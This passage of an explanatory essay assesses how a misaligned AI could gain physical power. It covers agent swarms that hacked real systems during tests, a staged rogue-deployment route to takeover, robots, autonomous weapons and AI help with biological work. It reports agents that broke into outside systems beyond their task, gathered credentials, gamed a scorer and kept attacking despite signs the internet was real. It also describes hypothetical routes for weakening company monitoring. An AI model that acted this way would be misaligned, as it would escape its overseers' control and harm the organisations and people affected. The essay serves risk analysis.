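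OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but an incident that investigators have already studied is easier to catch than a new one. The staff on call in June also lacked the current rule, under which responders to the most severe alerts have 30 minutes to establish that an alert is false and are otherwise expected to pause the activity.

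Thirty minutes would have been easily fast enough for the Hugging Face intrusion, which took days, but it might be too slow once an intruder already controls physical equipment. The attackers in Ukraine spent months getting into position and only minutes switching off the power, so defenders needed to catch them during the preparation.

### Other tests that reached real systems

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic found them on 24 July, though the earliest dated from April. Neither of the two organisations it had reached had noticed the break-in. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January.

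In all four cases, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left the connection open. Each copy of the model worked alone and did not try to hide what it had done. One model published harmful software that ran on 15 real outside systems, then used stolen credentials to get into a security company's database.

The January intrusion went undetected for about seven months and the earliest of the other three for about three months, both much longer than the one at Hugging Face. Hundreds of agents making thousands of failed attempts are easier to spot than a single agent that gets in through a weak password. An AI trying to reach physical equipment would benefit from a quiet intrusion, because it could use the time to learn how the equipment worked.

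Other organisations have had similar incidents. In August, the AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The testers had deliberately given it internet access. Axios reports that Meta has said its models also hacked real systems during testing. Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

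### Bad security or bad behaviour

Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, thinks talk of rogue AI misses the point. He told the Associated Press that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" in test environments with extremely lax security (Ortutay, 2026, *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*). Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne, who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, calls the Hugging Face hack negligence.

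Some of OpenAI's findings support them. Its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around obstacles in unintended ways. OpenAI had also chosen to run the original test with reduced safeguards. When it later repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT in normal use, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than 100-fold, so a model's behaviour depends a great deal on its setting.

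But bad security explains only part of what the agents did. Some stopped working on their assigned problems and looked for access and credentials that might be useful to the group. OpenAI concluded that the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the three investigators also doubt that better security controls alone would prevent a repeat as agents become more capable.

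In July, Anthropic described its own cases as closer to operational failures, because the models had believed they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded instead that the models tended to misread evidence that the internet was real. When researchers reran parts of the most serious case with clearer signs that Claude Mythos 5 was not in a simulation, it kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic still found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond the exercise.

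Misra's explanation is more reassuring about an agent's motives than about the safety of physical equipment. An agent that breaks into a server because its task seems to require it might break into a pump controller for the same reason, and its lack of ambitions of its own would not protect the people who depend on the pump. If the problem is mainly security, companies can do a lot by isolating test environments from important systems. Agents at work are harder to isolate because they need access to real systems to be useful.

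### More than halfway to takeover

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, drew a much more alarming conclusion. Six months earlier, researchers knew of cheating such as a single agent editing a test so that it passed. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" from that kind of cheating to a full AI takeover.

This is Cotra's judgement of how far the agents' behaviour had moved in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness, not a probability or a measurement. The change was large by those standards, but the agents' physical reach did not change, because they controlled no equipment before or after.

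In an explanation added to *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* two days later, Cotra describes a route that would begin inside an AI company. Agents would first establish a "rogue deployment", copies that keep running on the company's computers without its knowledge. Cotra expects that leading agents will probably be able to do this within six months. They could then bring newer models into the group and weaken the company's monitoring. As the company handed over more of its work, the agents could gain control of how it developed later AI systems. They could seize "hard power" only at the end, when governments and armies might fully depend on those systems.

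Cotra's six months apply only to the first step, and Cotra gives no date and little detail for the last. One reader asked what the physical mechanism would be, listed possibilities such as a robot coup and a biological weapon, and objected that most would not be available within six months. That objection applies better to the last step. Hacking would give the agents control of the company, but the means of physical control would come from people who trusted its products, so this route could fail if governments kept those means out of the systems' reach.

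The July agents also lacked some of the behaviour this route requires. They worked hard to fool an automatic scorer, but Greenblatt reports that they seldom seemed motivated to deceive humans. Cotra accepts that they were not trying very hard to be sneaky, but thinks they easily could have been. That second claim is a guess, but it would be unwise to rely on future agents being equally careless.

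### Taking over the internet

Two weeks after Cotra's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for AI companies to slow down. He worries that in 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one in July could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", a network of hijacked computers under common control (quoted in Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*). He puts the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, hundreds of times California's threshold for a catastrophe.

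Several security experts found the idea of AI agents taking over the internet far-fetched. Numa Dhamani of the security firm iVerify told Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, that taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible because it runs on so many different networks and technologies. Dhamani would rather ask what "take over" means in practice. That is the right question for physical leverage, because a million hijacked laptops could do great economic damage with almost no direct physical effect, while one hijacked controller at a chemical plant might be enough to cause an evacuation.

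Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute points out that an AI botnet would also need models and computing power. An ordinary botnet costs little to run once it has hijacked its machines. Agents that use a commercial model depend on a company that can monitor them and cut them off, and agents that use an open model still have to run on somebody's chips. The July agents depended on OpenAI's chips, so OpenAI could stop them by ending the test runs.

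John Thickstun of Cornell University told Ortutay that fears of an internet takeover would be more realistic if there were evidence that models could replicate themselves on other systems. Palisade Research had published such evidence in May, though the targets were easy ones prepared for the test. Thickstun's other point, that the smartest models need massive data centres, is stronger. That need would limit a swarm of the best models, but it would be much less of a limit on a swarm of smaller open models, some of which run on one or two chips.

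Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that agents could have a global impact by compromising just a few widely used software providers. In 2024, a faulty update from one software company accidentally grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. But disrupting a hospital's computers is easier than controlling its equipment, and an attacker who can only disrupt systems has much less power over people than one who can also decide when those systems work again.

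The physical systems most vulnerable to attack may belong to small organisations. Ortutay notes that a company like Google can strengthen its defences quickly, but a hospital or water treatment plant can take years to fix known weaknesses. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on technological risks, doubts that an AI would have a clear motive to hack a hospital and finds it easier to imagine people using AI to attack critical infrastructure for money or political ends. A water treatment plant would need the same protection against an AI acting alone or people using one, starting with pumps that its staff can still run by hand.

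## Robots, factories and weapons

A plant that can run without computers still needs workers, and so does the data centre where an AI runs. Robots matter for takeover mainly because they could replace the people who repair the computers, mend the power lines and deliver the fuel.

An AI could command existing machines. It could have new machines built, which takes a factory, materials and suppliers. Or it could run an industry that maintains itself, in which robots dig the ore, make the chips, generate the electricity and repair each other.

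Existing machines are the quickest to use. RAND raises the possibility that millions of robots will be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. It worries about combining very advanced AI with agile, dexterous robots that carry their own computers, which would let them keep working after somebody cuts the network. RAND still expects the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings, and it found few restrictions, if any, that a country could adopt without risking its competitiveness. Hijacked robots would need charging and spare parts, so if they were unarmed, their owners could probably wait for them to stop working.

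New machines would let an AI do more physical work, in places it chose, but it would still depend on companies run by people for motors and chips. An industry that maintained itself would end that dependence, and people could no longer stop the AI by refusing to work for it. According to *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, a post on the forum LessWrong, such an industry would probably include humanoid robots, "not as weapons but as operators of human machinery". Existing lorries, lathes and cranes are built for human operators, so humanoid robots would let the AI use them instead of replacing them. In the post's scenario, an AI that has secretly taken over a country is most vulnerable to attack from outside while it is still building its robots.

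### What robots can do

In November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's most capable vision-language-action model, a type of model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Google DeepMind and the robot maker Apptronik tested it on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Humanoid robots picked loose metal brackets out of bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed, succeeding 96% of the time.

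The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that a second model tracked the overall job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. Google has not disclosed how many attempts the robots made, how long the trial lasted or how fast the line moved. If the 96% success rate applies to each bracket, a robot that handled 500 in a shift would get 20 wrong, and someone would have to correct them.

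The model's results on other tasks varied widely. It closed the lid of a toolbox in 93% of attempts and moved a hanging mug to a table in 75%, but swept rubbish into a dustpan in only 52%, according to another Chinese report, 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). The earlier model used for comparison never succeeded at the dustpan or lid task, so progress is fast.

General-purpose language models can direct robots too. Google's SayCan system, which Ahn, Brohan and colleagues described in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022), used one to plan jobs for a wheeled robot with one arm. When someone reported a spilled drink, for example, the model could have the robot find a sponge, pick it up and bring it over. The model chose each step from a list of skills the robot had already learned, and the system estimated which of them would work at that moment. An AI that learned mostly from text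 can therefore direct a body to some extent, as long as the body can already carry out each step.

These tests leave out most of what an AI without human help would need from robots. In the factory, people had installed the robots and supplied the bins of brackets. None of the published results covers a robot that repairs another robot, traces a fault in a transformer or climbs a pylon in the rain. A more useful figure would be the hours of human help needed per hour of robot work. If that figure stayed above zero for any essential job, the AI would still need people.

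Google also released a test of whether robots resist harmful requests disguised as normal ones. 凤凰网 reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon model, which is not the one that moved the arms, resisted 99.5% of them, up from 82% for an earlier model. This resistance would help against someone who tries to talk a robot into doing harm, but not if a hostile AI replaced the robot's software.

### Growing a robot industry

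The International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024 and about 4.7 million at work, 9% more than a year earlier. Most are arms fixed to a factory floor. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped only about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

How soon robots could replace human labour depends heavily on how fast their numbers double. If they double every *d* years, growing from *N*<sub>0</sub> robots to *N* takes

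$$t = d \times \log_2\frac{N}{N_0}$$

Suppose an AI starts with 13,000 humanoid robots and needs 13 million, equal to less than half a percent of the world's workforce. That thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings. At 9% a year, the recent growth rate for industrial robots, the total doubles about every eight years, so reaching 13 million would take about 80 years.

*The industrial explosion*, which describes AI-directed workers raising output tenfold, gives a much faster rate for the next stage. It argues that once robots had replaced human labour, they and their factories could reproduce about once a year, even with current physical technology. At that rate, the same AI would have its 13 million robots in ten years. If a fifth of the robots wore out each year, the total would grow by 80% a year instead of 100%, and reaching 13 million would take almost twelve years.

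A 1980 NASA study, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, arrived at a similar rate. It sketched a 100-ton factory on the Moon that would copy itself in a year but import the parts that were hardest to make, such as microchips, from Earth. An AI without human suppliers couldn't import them, and a factory that makes 99% of its own parts still stops when it runs out of the other 1%. Chip plants usually take years to build, so robots would have to build them much faster or start with a large stock of chips.

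Humanoid numbers could well grow faster than this for a while. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has described several takeover scenarios, argued in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that car factories could switch to making robots, much as they switched to weapons in the Second World War. The world makes about 90 million motor vehicles a year, and a humanoid weighs perhaps a twentieth as much as a car, so the same weight of robots would be more than a billion a year. Weight is a poor guide to what the factories could produce, though, because no car plant makes mechanical hands. Such growth would also depend on people for steel, chips and electricity, so it would be weak evidence of how fast robots could multiply without them.

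A patient AI might not need a complete industry. Solar panels can work for decades, and a few robots could salvage chips and panels from abandoned buildings while they slowly rebuilt the rest. They could also build a simpler chip industry than today's, which companies designed to be cheap rather than easy to restart. This is physically possible, but without people the grid would probably fail within days, and the AI would lose nearly all of its computing power. Any people who survived would then face a much weaker opponent. An AI that could wait would do better to let humans build the robots first, since they seem eager to build them.

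### The case that armies will hand over the weapons

An AI might not have to build robots if armies built them and put it in charge. *Misaligned AIs could use killer robots to take over*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, makes this argument. In the most common version, armed forces buy large numbers of AI-enabled drones and other weapons, and give an AI control of them because people are too slow. If the AI is misaligned and nobody has noticed, it would then have the means to defeat the people who bought the weapons. Many coups have ended because soldiers refused orders, but an army of machines would have few soldiers who could do so.

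Armies might accept this because of rivalry. Ajeya Cotra, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, compares AI to police cars, which the police need because criminals have cars. Cotra expects every country's military to eventually depend wholly on AI for protection against other countries' AI-run forces. The companies making these systems would probably train them in similar ways, so the same fault could appear on both sides. Misaligned American and Chinese systems might even cooperate to disempower both governments, despite having different goals.

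Cotra thinks the danger exists even if the AI does exactly what its maker wants. One company could get so far ahead that a government had no other company to turn to, and the company's AI might obey the chief executive over the president. Cotra would require companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to put the law above the company's orders. Someone outside the company would have to check compliance with both rules.

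### Steckler's objection

Jake Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, argues that seizing hard power is much more difficult than these stories suggest. Steckler, who has commanded a company in the US military, takes hacking by AI agents seriously but doubts that it leads to the overthrow of governments. An AI would have to want to do it, be physically able to defeat or deter armed forces, and deal with people careless enough to give it the chance. It would then need some combination of the following:

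- It could take control of an existing arsenal, most likely drones and other systems that the military had already handed over to AI.
- It could build its own arsenal, in factories of its own, in automated factories it had taken over, or by persuading enough people to make the weapons.
- It could get armed forces not to fight, by pressing leaders to order them to stand down or by controlling something as dangerous as the nuclear arsenal.

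#### Taking over an arsenal

Steckler's best evidence is an inventory of the US military, which has more than two million troops and roughly 750 bases abroad. It operates thousands of fighters and bombers, hundreds of warships, thousands of tanks and artillery pieces, and millions of small arms. Most of this equipment is locked up, needs people to operate it and has no internet connection. Steckler alone was responsible for about $400 million worth of it, including attack helicopters and reconnaissance drones. He writes that AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid.

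Drones, too, still depend on people. Most of those that armies call AI-enabled have human pilots and use narrow AI, not the general-purpose models that worry Cotra. Someone has to switch on a small attack drone by hand before it flies, and crews load larger ones onto catapults. An AI that took over such a drone's software would still need people to launch it.

Some weapons act without supervision, within narrow limits. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* describes the Phalanx, a ship's gun that can pick out and shoot incoming missiles by itself once an operator switches it to that mode. Some missiles find their own radar target after a pilot has fired them. In both cases a person decides when to start, and the weapon can do little beyond what its designers built it for.

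The inventory is less reassuring about how well people could use the equipment. A helicopter that no hacker can disable still needs fuel, ammunition and a crew that knows where to go. Armies increasingly use AI to work that out. According to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026), NATO declared its Maven Smart System fully operational in August 2026. The system gives headquarters a picture of what is happening and helps them decide faster. At a Senate hearing that The Cipher Brief covered, Senator Elissa Slotkin said that all the American armed services use Anthropic's AI. An AI with a role like Maven's could mislead an army without controlling any of its weapons, though the army would still have those weapons once it found out.

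#### Building one, or talking the army down

An AI building an arsenal would face all the delays of building a robot industry, and governments watch weapons production closely. The easiest way to make weapons openly is to have a government order them, but then the AI would again depend on an army that trusts it.

Making an army stand down needs the least equipment. A weapons inventory offers little protection against this, because a guarded helicopter stays in its hangar if the commander orders it. But such an order passes through many people, and some of them will ask why. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw a warning of five incoming American missiles and judged that the system was faulty, since a real attack would have involved far more. Rodriguez recalls the case to introduce an interview with Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the team behind the Pentagon's first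 policy on autonomous weapons. Scharre asks whether an AI in Petrov's place would have shown the same judgement. The case also suggests that an AI could not count on officers to believe whatever their screens showed.

#### Slow armies

Steckler does not think the American military will hand over control quickly, because it has trouble replacing even plainly outdated equipment. Some cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns and motor vehicles made them obsolete. The Defense Department used eight-inch floppy disks, a technology from the 1970s, in its nuclear command system until 2019. In 1986 the Air Force recommended replacing the A-10, an attack aircraft it had fielded in 1975, but it was still flying the plane in 2025.

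*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), a paper in a national security journal, gives a different reason to expect delay. It argues that AI succeeds in business because institutions there provide favourable conditions, which may be missing in war. For example, a warehouse can keep its shelves in the same place for its robots, but an enemy will deliberately disrupt the conditions that military robots rely on.

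Steckler's examples show how slowly armies discard old equipment, but armies can adopt new equipment faster than that. The country whose army had horses in the 1940s built about 300,000 military aircraft during the war. Ukraine made few drones before the Russian invasion of 2022 and more than a million in 2024. An air force can also keep its A-10s for sentimental or political reasons while it comes to depend on AI for everything else. Old equipment does support Steckler's argument, because an AI that controlled every new drone would still face the helicopters, tanks and rifles that armies hadn't yet replaced.

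#### Whether the obstacles multiply

Steckler admits that no single obstacle is insurmountable, but argues that the worst cases are improbable by default because they require many unlikely things to happen together. This argument is sound if the obstacles are independent, meaning that overcoming one does not make the others easier to overcome.

Many of these obstacles are linked. A major war could bring money for autonomous weapons, relax the rules on using them and cut the number of people available to launch them, all within a year or two. An AI that could deceive the engineers who test it might also be able to deceive the officers who deploy it. Multiplying the chances of overcoming each obstacle as though they were independent would therefore underestimate the chance of a takeover. Steckler's three approaches are also partly alternatives, so an AI that failed at one might succeed at another.

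Obstacles can also disappear one at a time over many years. Steckler answers that the world will become more alert to AI in the meantime. It probably will, but a government that fears a rival's AI may respond by buying more of its own rather than by becoming more cautious. His argument is strongest against a sudden takeover in the next few years, while crews still have to launch the drones, and is weaker for later periods.

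### Signs of how fast armies are moving

In the same interview, Scharre agrees with Cotra that competition may push people out of military decisions even if nobody wants that. He also agrees with Steckler that today's drones are largely remote controlled, and he expects the change to take decades.

Part of the pressure comes from how armies are organised. No general can give direct orders to 10,000 soldiers, so armies have battalions and smaller units, each with its own commander. Scharre explains in the 80,000 Hours transcript that robot swarms would not need this structure, because they could coordinate among themselves. An army would get the full benefit only by removing layers of officers, who are also best placed to notice a strange order and refuse it. The Pentagon has already launched a $100 million prize for voice-controlled drone swarms, according to Transformer's *What you need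 to know about autonomous weapons*.

The companies that make the most capable models could slow this down. Transformer reports that OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon keeps its models in the cloud and off devices. OpenAI presents this restriction as a way to keep its models out of fully autonomous weapons, because a weapon that must choose a target instantly cannot wait for a response from a distant data centre. But a model in the cloud could still recommend where to send the weapon, and other companies' models may soon be small enough to run on the weapon itself.

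In September 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of robots and drones across the armed forces. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth cited Ukraine in calling for a system built to adapt quickly. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November requires the command to begin operating on 1 October 2027, and that the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January.

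One year is quick for a new four-star headquarters, and the memo suggests that the Pentagon will not wait for Congress. The command needs new legislation, but without it the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". This is evidence that the military does not always take decades. But a headquarters is much easier to create than an arsenal, and Hegseth announced this one partly because the department was struggling to buy and deploy drones in large numbers. The plan also creates new military careers in robotics, which for now means more people working with the machines. To judge whether an army is handing over control, it would help to know how many people it needs to launch and direct each drone, and how quickly that number is falling.

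International law is unlikely to slow work on autonomous weapons soon. On 21 November 2026, countries at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to spend two more years working on a possible accord on these weapons, without committing to binding rules. Seven countries had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook, but decisions require consensus, so any single country can block one. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that activists blamed Russia and the United States in particular. The activists also said that armed drones able to strike targets independently had already appeared in a few conflict zones, though not yet widely. The talks are due to produce a text by 2028, some months after the Pentagon's new command is supposed to open.

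## Bioengineering

An AI would need a large industry to build a robot army, but living things multiply by themselves, as rabbits did after settlers released them in Australia.

Bioengineering means altering living things, or making biological material, for a purpose. Most of it goes into medicines, crops and research. It appears in almost every published list of routes because a small act could have a large and lasting effect. If every infected person passed a disease to two others, the number of new cases in the twentieth round of infection would be

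$$2^{20} \approx 1\ \text{million}$$

Outbreaks slow as people become immune or stay home, but RAND's study of human extinction could not rule out a pandemic as a cause.

Biology is a better means of destroying things than of running them, because nobody can direct an organism after its release. An AI could make demands by threatening a release, but if it carried out the threat, it would have no more control over the result than anyone else.

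Warnings about AI and biology often fail to distinguish three claims: that AI can supply knowledge, that it can help a person do laboratory work, and that it could carry out a project itself. The evidence is strong for the first claim and mixed for the second. Researchers have not yet demonstrated anything close to a project carried out without people.

### Supplying knowledge

In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a research group that tests AI models. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio et al.) reported that by July 2026 AI had passed PhD-level experts on some tests of knowledge that could be misused, and that people could consistently get around the safeguards.

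Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested whether AI can give such knowledge to people who lack it. They gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, some with leading AI models of the time and some with only the internet. Answers were 4.16 times as accurate with AI (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

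The AI models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices were not using the models' full abilities. The study was small and only partly randomised, because ten participants alternated between working with and without AI. Still, the effect was large. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

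AI also helps non-experts plan laboratory work. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that they were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for one difficult procedure with AI as with the internet alone. AISI checked feasibility in a real laboratory.

#### Why developers added safeguards

According to Bengio and colleagues in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons. This is weaker evidence than proof of danger, but if developers waited for proof, it might come only from an outbreak. Anthropic's trials, in which Claude gave novices notable help, contributed to its stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4, according to Zhang and colleagues. Earlier trials of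 this kind had as few as 8 to 10 participants.

Safeguards also block harmless research. In August 2026 Anthropic loosened Claude Fable 5's safeguards to reduce false alarms, so the model blocked about 85% fewer biology requests (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Anthropic kept the ban on work with clear potential for misuse.

#### Tests with experts

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model passes the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It passes the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a version of its model with looser safeguards for vetted users, concludes with some uncertainty that the model passes the lower threshold but not the higher one. Anthropic had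 called the same decision for the earlier Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models, and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced groups.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of a later exercise in which teams had 16 hours to write reports on demanding scenarios with the help of Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, but they scored no report above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very good at searching the literature and analysing data, but it cited papers of little relevance and presented minor variations as new ideas.

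Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of the higher threshold, but asks what score would have crossed it and doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability. In a review of the decision on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR objects that tests this important may have involved fewer than ten experts. With so few people, one unusually good or bad team could change the result.

### Helping a person at the bench

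Someone who knows the theory of biology may still fail at the practical work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with that work.

In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Everyone had five tasks, ranging from measuring small volumes of liquid to procedures lasting several days. Nobody taught them the methods or told them which materials to use.

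Four people with AI and five without it finished the core set of three tasks, which was the main measure. The researchers had expected far more people in both groups to finish, as had the experts and experienced forecasters who made predictions.

| Finished the core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption in planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Average forecast | 12.0% | 27.0% |
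| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance (P = 0.759). But so few people finished that even if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the benefit.

Other measures favoured AI slightly. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks and got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In a task to keep cells alive and growing, 68.8% of people succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made people somewhat less likely to succeed or more than twice as likely.

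#### Why high scores did not carry over

Experts write most test questions in technical language and would probably recognise a bad answer, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. Some participants also made little use of what the models could do, and 40% of those with AI never showed it a picture. But those who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, so more use would not necessarily have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to follow a technique by watching it than by reading a description.

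*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, attributes more of the failure to the AI. It looked at a task whose first step, choosing materials and a method, participants could do entirely on a computer. The trial had recorded 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, but only 12 finished the task, so most of the others seemed to have failed at the practical work.

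The participants' notebooks showed that many had requested extra materials and then used the wrong ones, often after bad advice from the AI. Only 29 people had used a combination that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded, almost twice the 21% rate that the original count implied. People who chose the right materials may also have been better with their hands, so the others would probably have succeeded less than 41% of the time even if they had used them. But advice is easier to improve than dexterity, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the AI's mistakes.

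The trial is therefore good evidence about mid-2025 models but weak evidence about current ones. Transformer also reports that novices in AISI's internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI. Some novices in the Massachusetts trial succeeded without AI, so the important number is how many more succeed with it than without it. Repeating the trial with current models and more participants would be the best way to find out.

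Even a large benefit in the lab might not raise the danger by the same amount. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would associate a fivefold benefit in a future trial with a doubled chance of a human-caused outbreak. These forecasters had badly overestimated the first trial's success rates, so their figure is only a rough guide. However, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard.

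### Running a project without people

An AI that carried out a biological project itself would have to plan the experiments, perform them, recognise failures and try again. AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, does part of this. Its AI agents turn a request in ordinary language into an experiment and operate the instruments. In one demonstration they stored a digital message in DNA and read it back.

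People still did much of the work. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, points out that people built and configured the laboratory, prepared materials, restocked supplies and fixed some equipment failures. They also interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations involved no living cells or animals.

Turner is more concerned that such a laboratory lets someone request an experiment without having the skill to do it. Only the people who set up the machines still need that skill. An AI with access to the request form could also get experiments done this way. Turner also distinguishes operational safety from biosecurity, since a laboratory can be very good at preventing spills and still never check whether anyone should be doing the experiment.

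Most automated laboratories are less flexible than AutoDNA. They can run long series of experiments, but people must program the procedures in advance, according to *LabApprentice* (2026). In an earlier project, one workflow for a mobile robot took more than a year to develop and debug. *LabApprentice* describes an attempt to have AI agents write the programs and check each step with the laboratory's own instruments. Its five tasks cover types of operation that account for 55 to 63% of the steps in three large collections of laboratory procedures, so even a robot that performed all those operations perfectly would leave more than a third of the steps to someone else.

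*LabVLA* (2026), which trains a robot model for laboratory work in simulation, acknowledges that its results fall well short of a system anyone would trust with a real experiment. Real equipment drifts out of adjustment, materials vary and samples get contaminated. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, says that laboratory robots are not widespread and that even advanced laboratories usually need human help.

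An AI could hire people to do the lab work instead. The trials with novices are an imperfect guide to this, because the novices directed the work and asked the AI for help. An AI in charge would not depend on a novice to ask the right question, but it would still need helpers who worked carefully, reported honestly, and didn't wonder what the work was for.

### Suppliers, staff and time

The materials, equipment and skilled help an AI would need in biology are mostly controlled by people with reasons to be careful. Suppliers decide whom to sell to, laboratory managers decide who may use the equipment, and staff have safety training that a courier or a plumber lacks. Hong and colleagues did not include obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory in their trial, so even a participant who completed every task skipped some of the steps at which somebody could refuse to help.

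Suppliers screen orders by checking who the customer is and what they want before sending anything that could be dangerous. Screening can stop a project before it does any harm, and it works the same way whether the customer is a person, an AI, or a person working for an AI. In the *Singapore Consensus*, Bengio and colleagues call for more research on screening that covers the global supply chain.

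Many human cells grown in a laboratory divide only about once a day, however fast an AI thinks. The wider dispute over trial and error includes how many attempts an AI would need. The slow growth of cells gives people time to intervene, but only if they can distinguish a dangerous project from the ordinary research in thousands of similar laboratories.

People could not count on undoing the release of a pathogen, so they would have to limit the damage. Disease surveillance, which means monitoring hospital records and test results for unusual illness, is meant to help them start early. If cases double every four days, health officials who notice the outbreak 12 days sooner face an eighth as many cases and may still be able to trace them all. In October 2026 the British government announced a laboratory that will use AI to strengthen the country's defences against biological threats, with up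 to £300 million in public money and company commitments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026).

Surveillance would also help with accidents. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that AI will lead more people to attempt more ambitious biology, including hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories with little safety training. That could mean more accidents even if everyone has good intentions and every AI follows its instructions.

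### Destroying its own support

An AI that killed most people with a disease would lose the workers it depends on. Even a much less deadly disease could damage the industry that keeps the AI running. COVID-19 killed well under 1% of the world's population but still contributed to a long shortage of computer chips. An AI that wanted to achieve anything afterwards would therefore have a strong reason not to release such a disease.

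The usual reply is that an AI would need people only until machines can maintain themselves, so a patient AI could let people build the robots before it released a pathogen. It might also release one too early, when its robots could maintain nearly everything except the part that fails first. The AI would then stop working, but the pathogen would already have killed people.

An AI with no interest in its own survival would have no such reason for restraint, and neither would a person who used AI to cause a disaster. Accidents do not involve a decision to cause harm.

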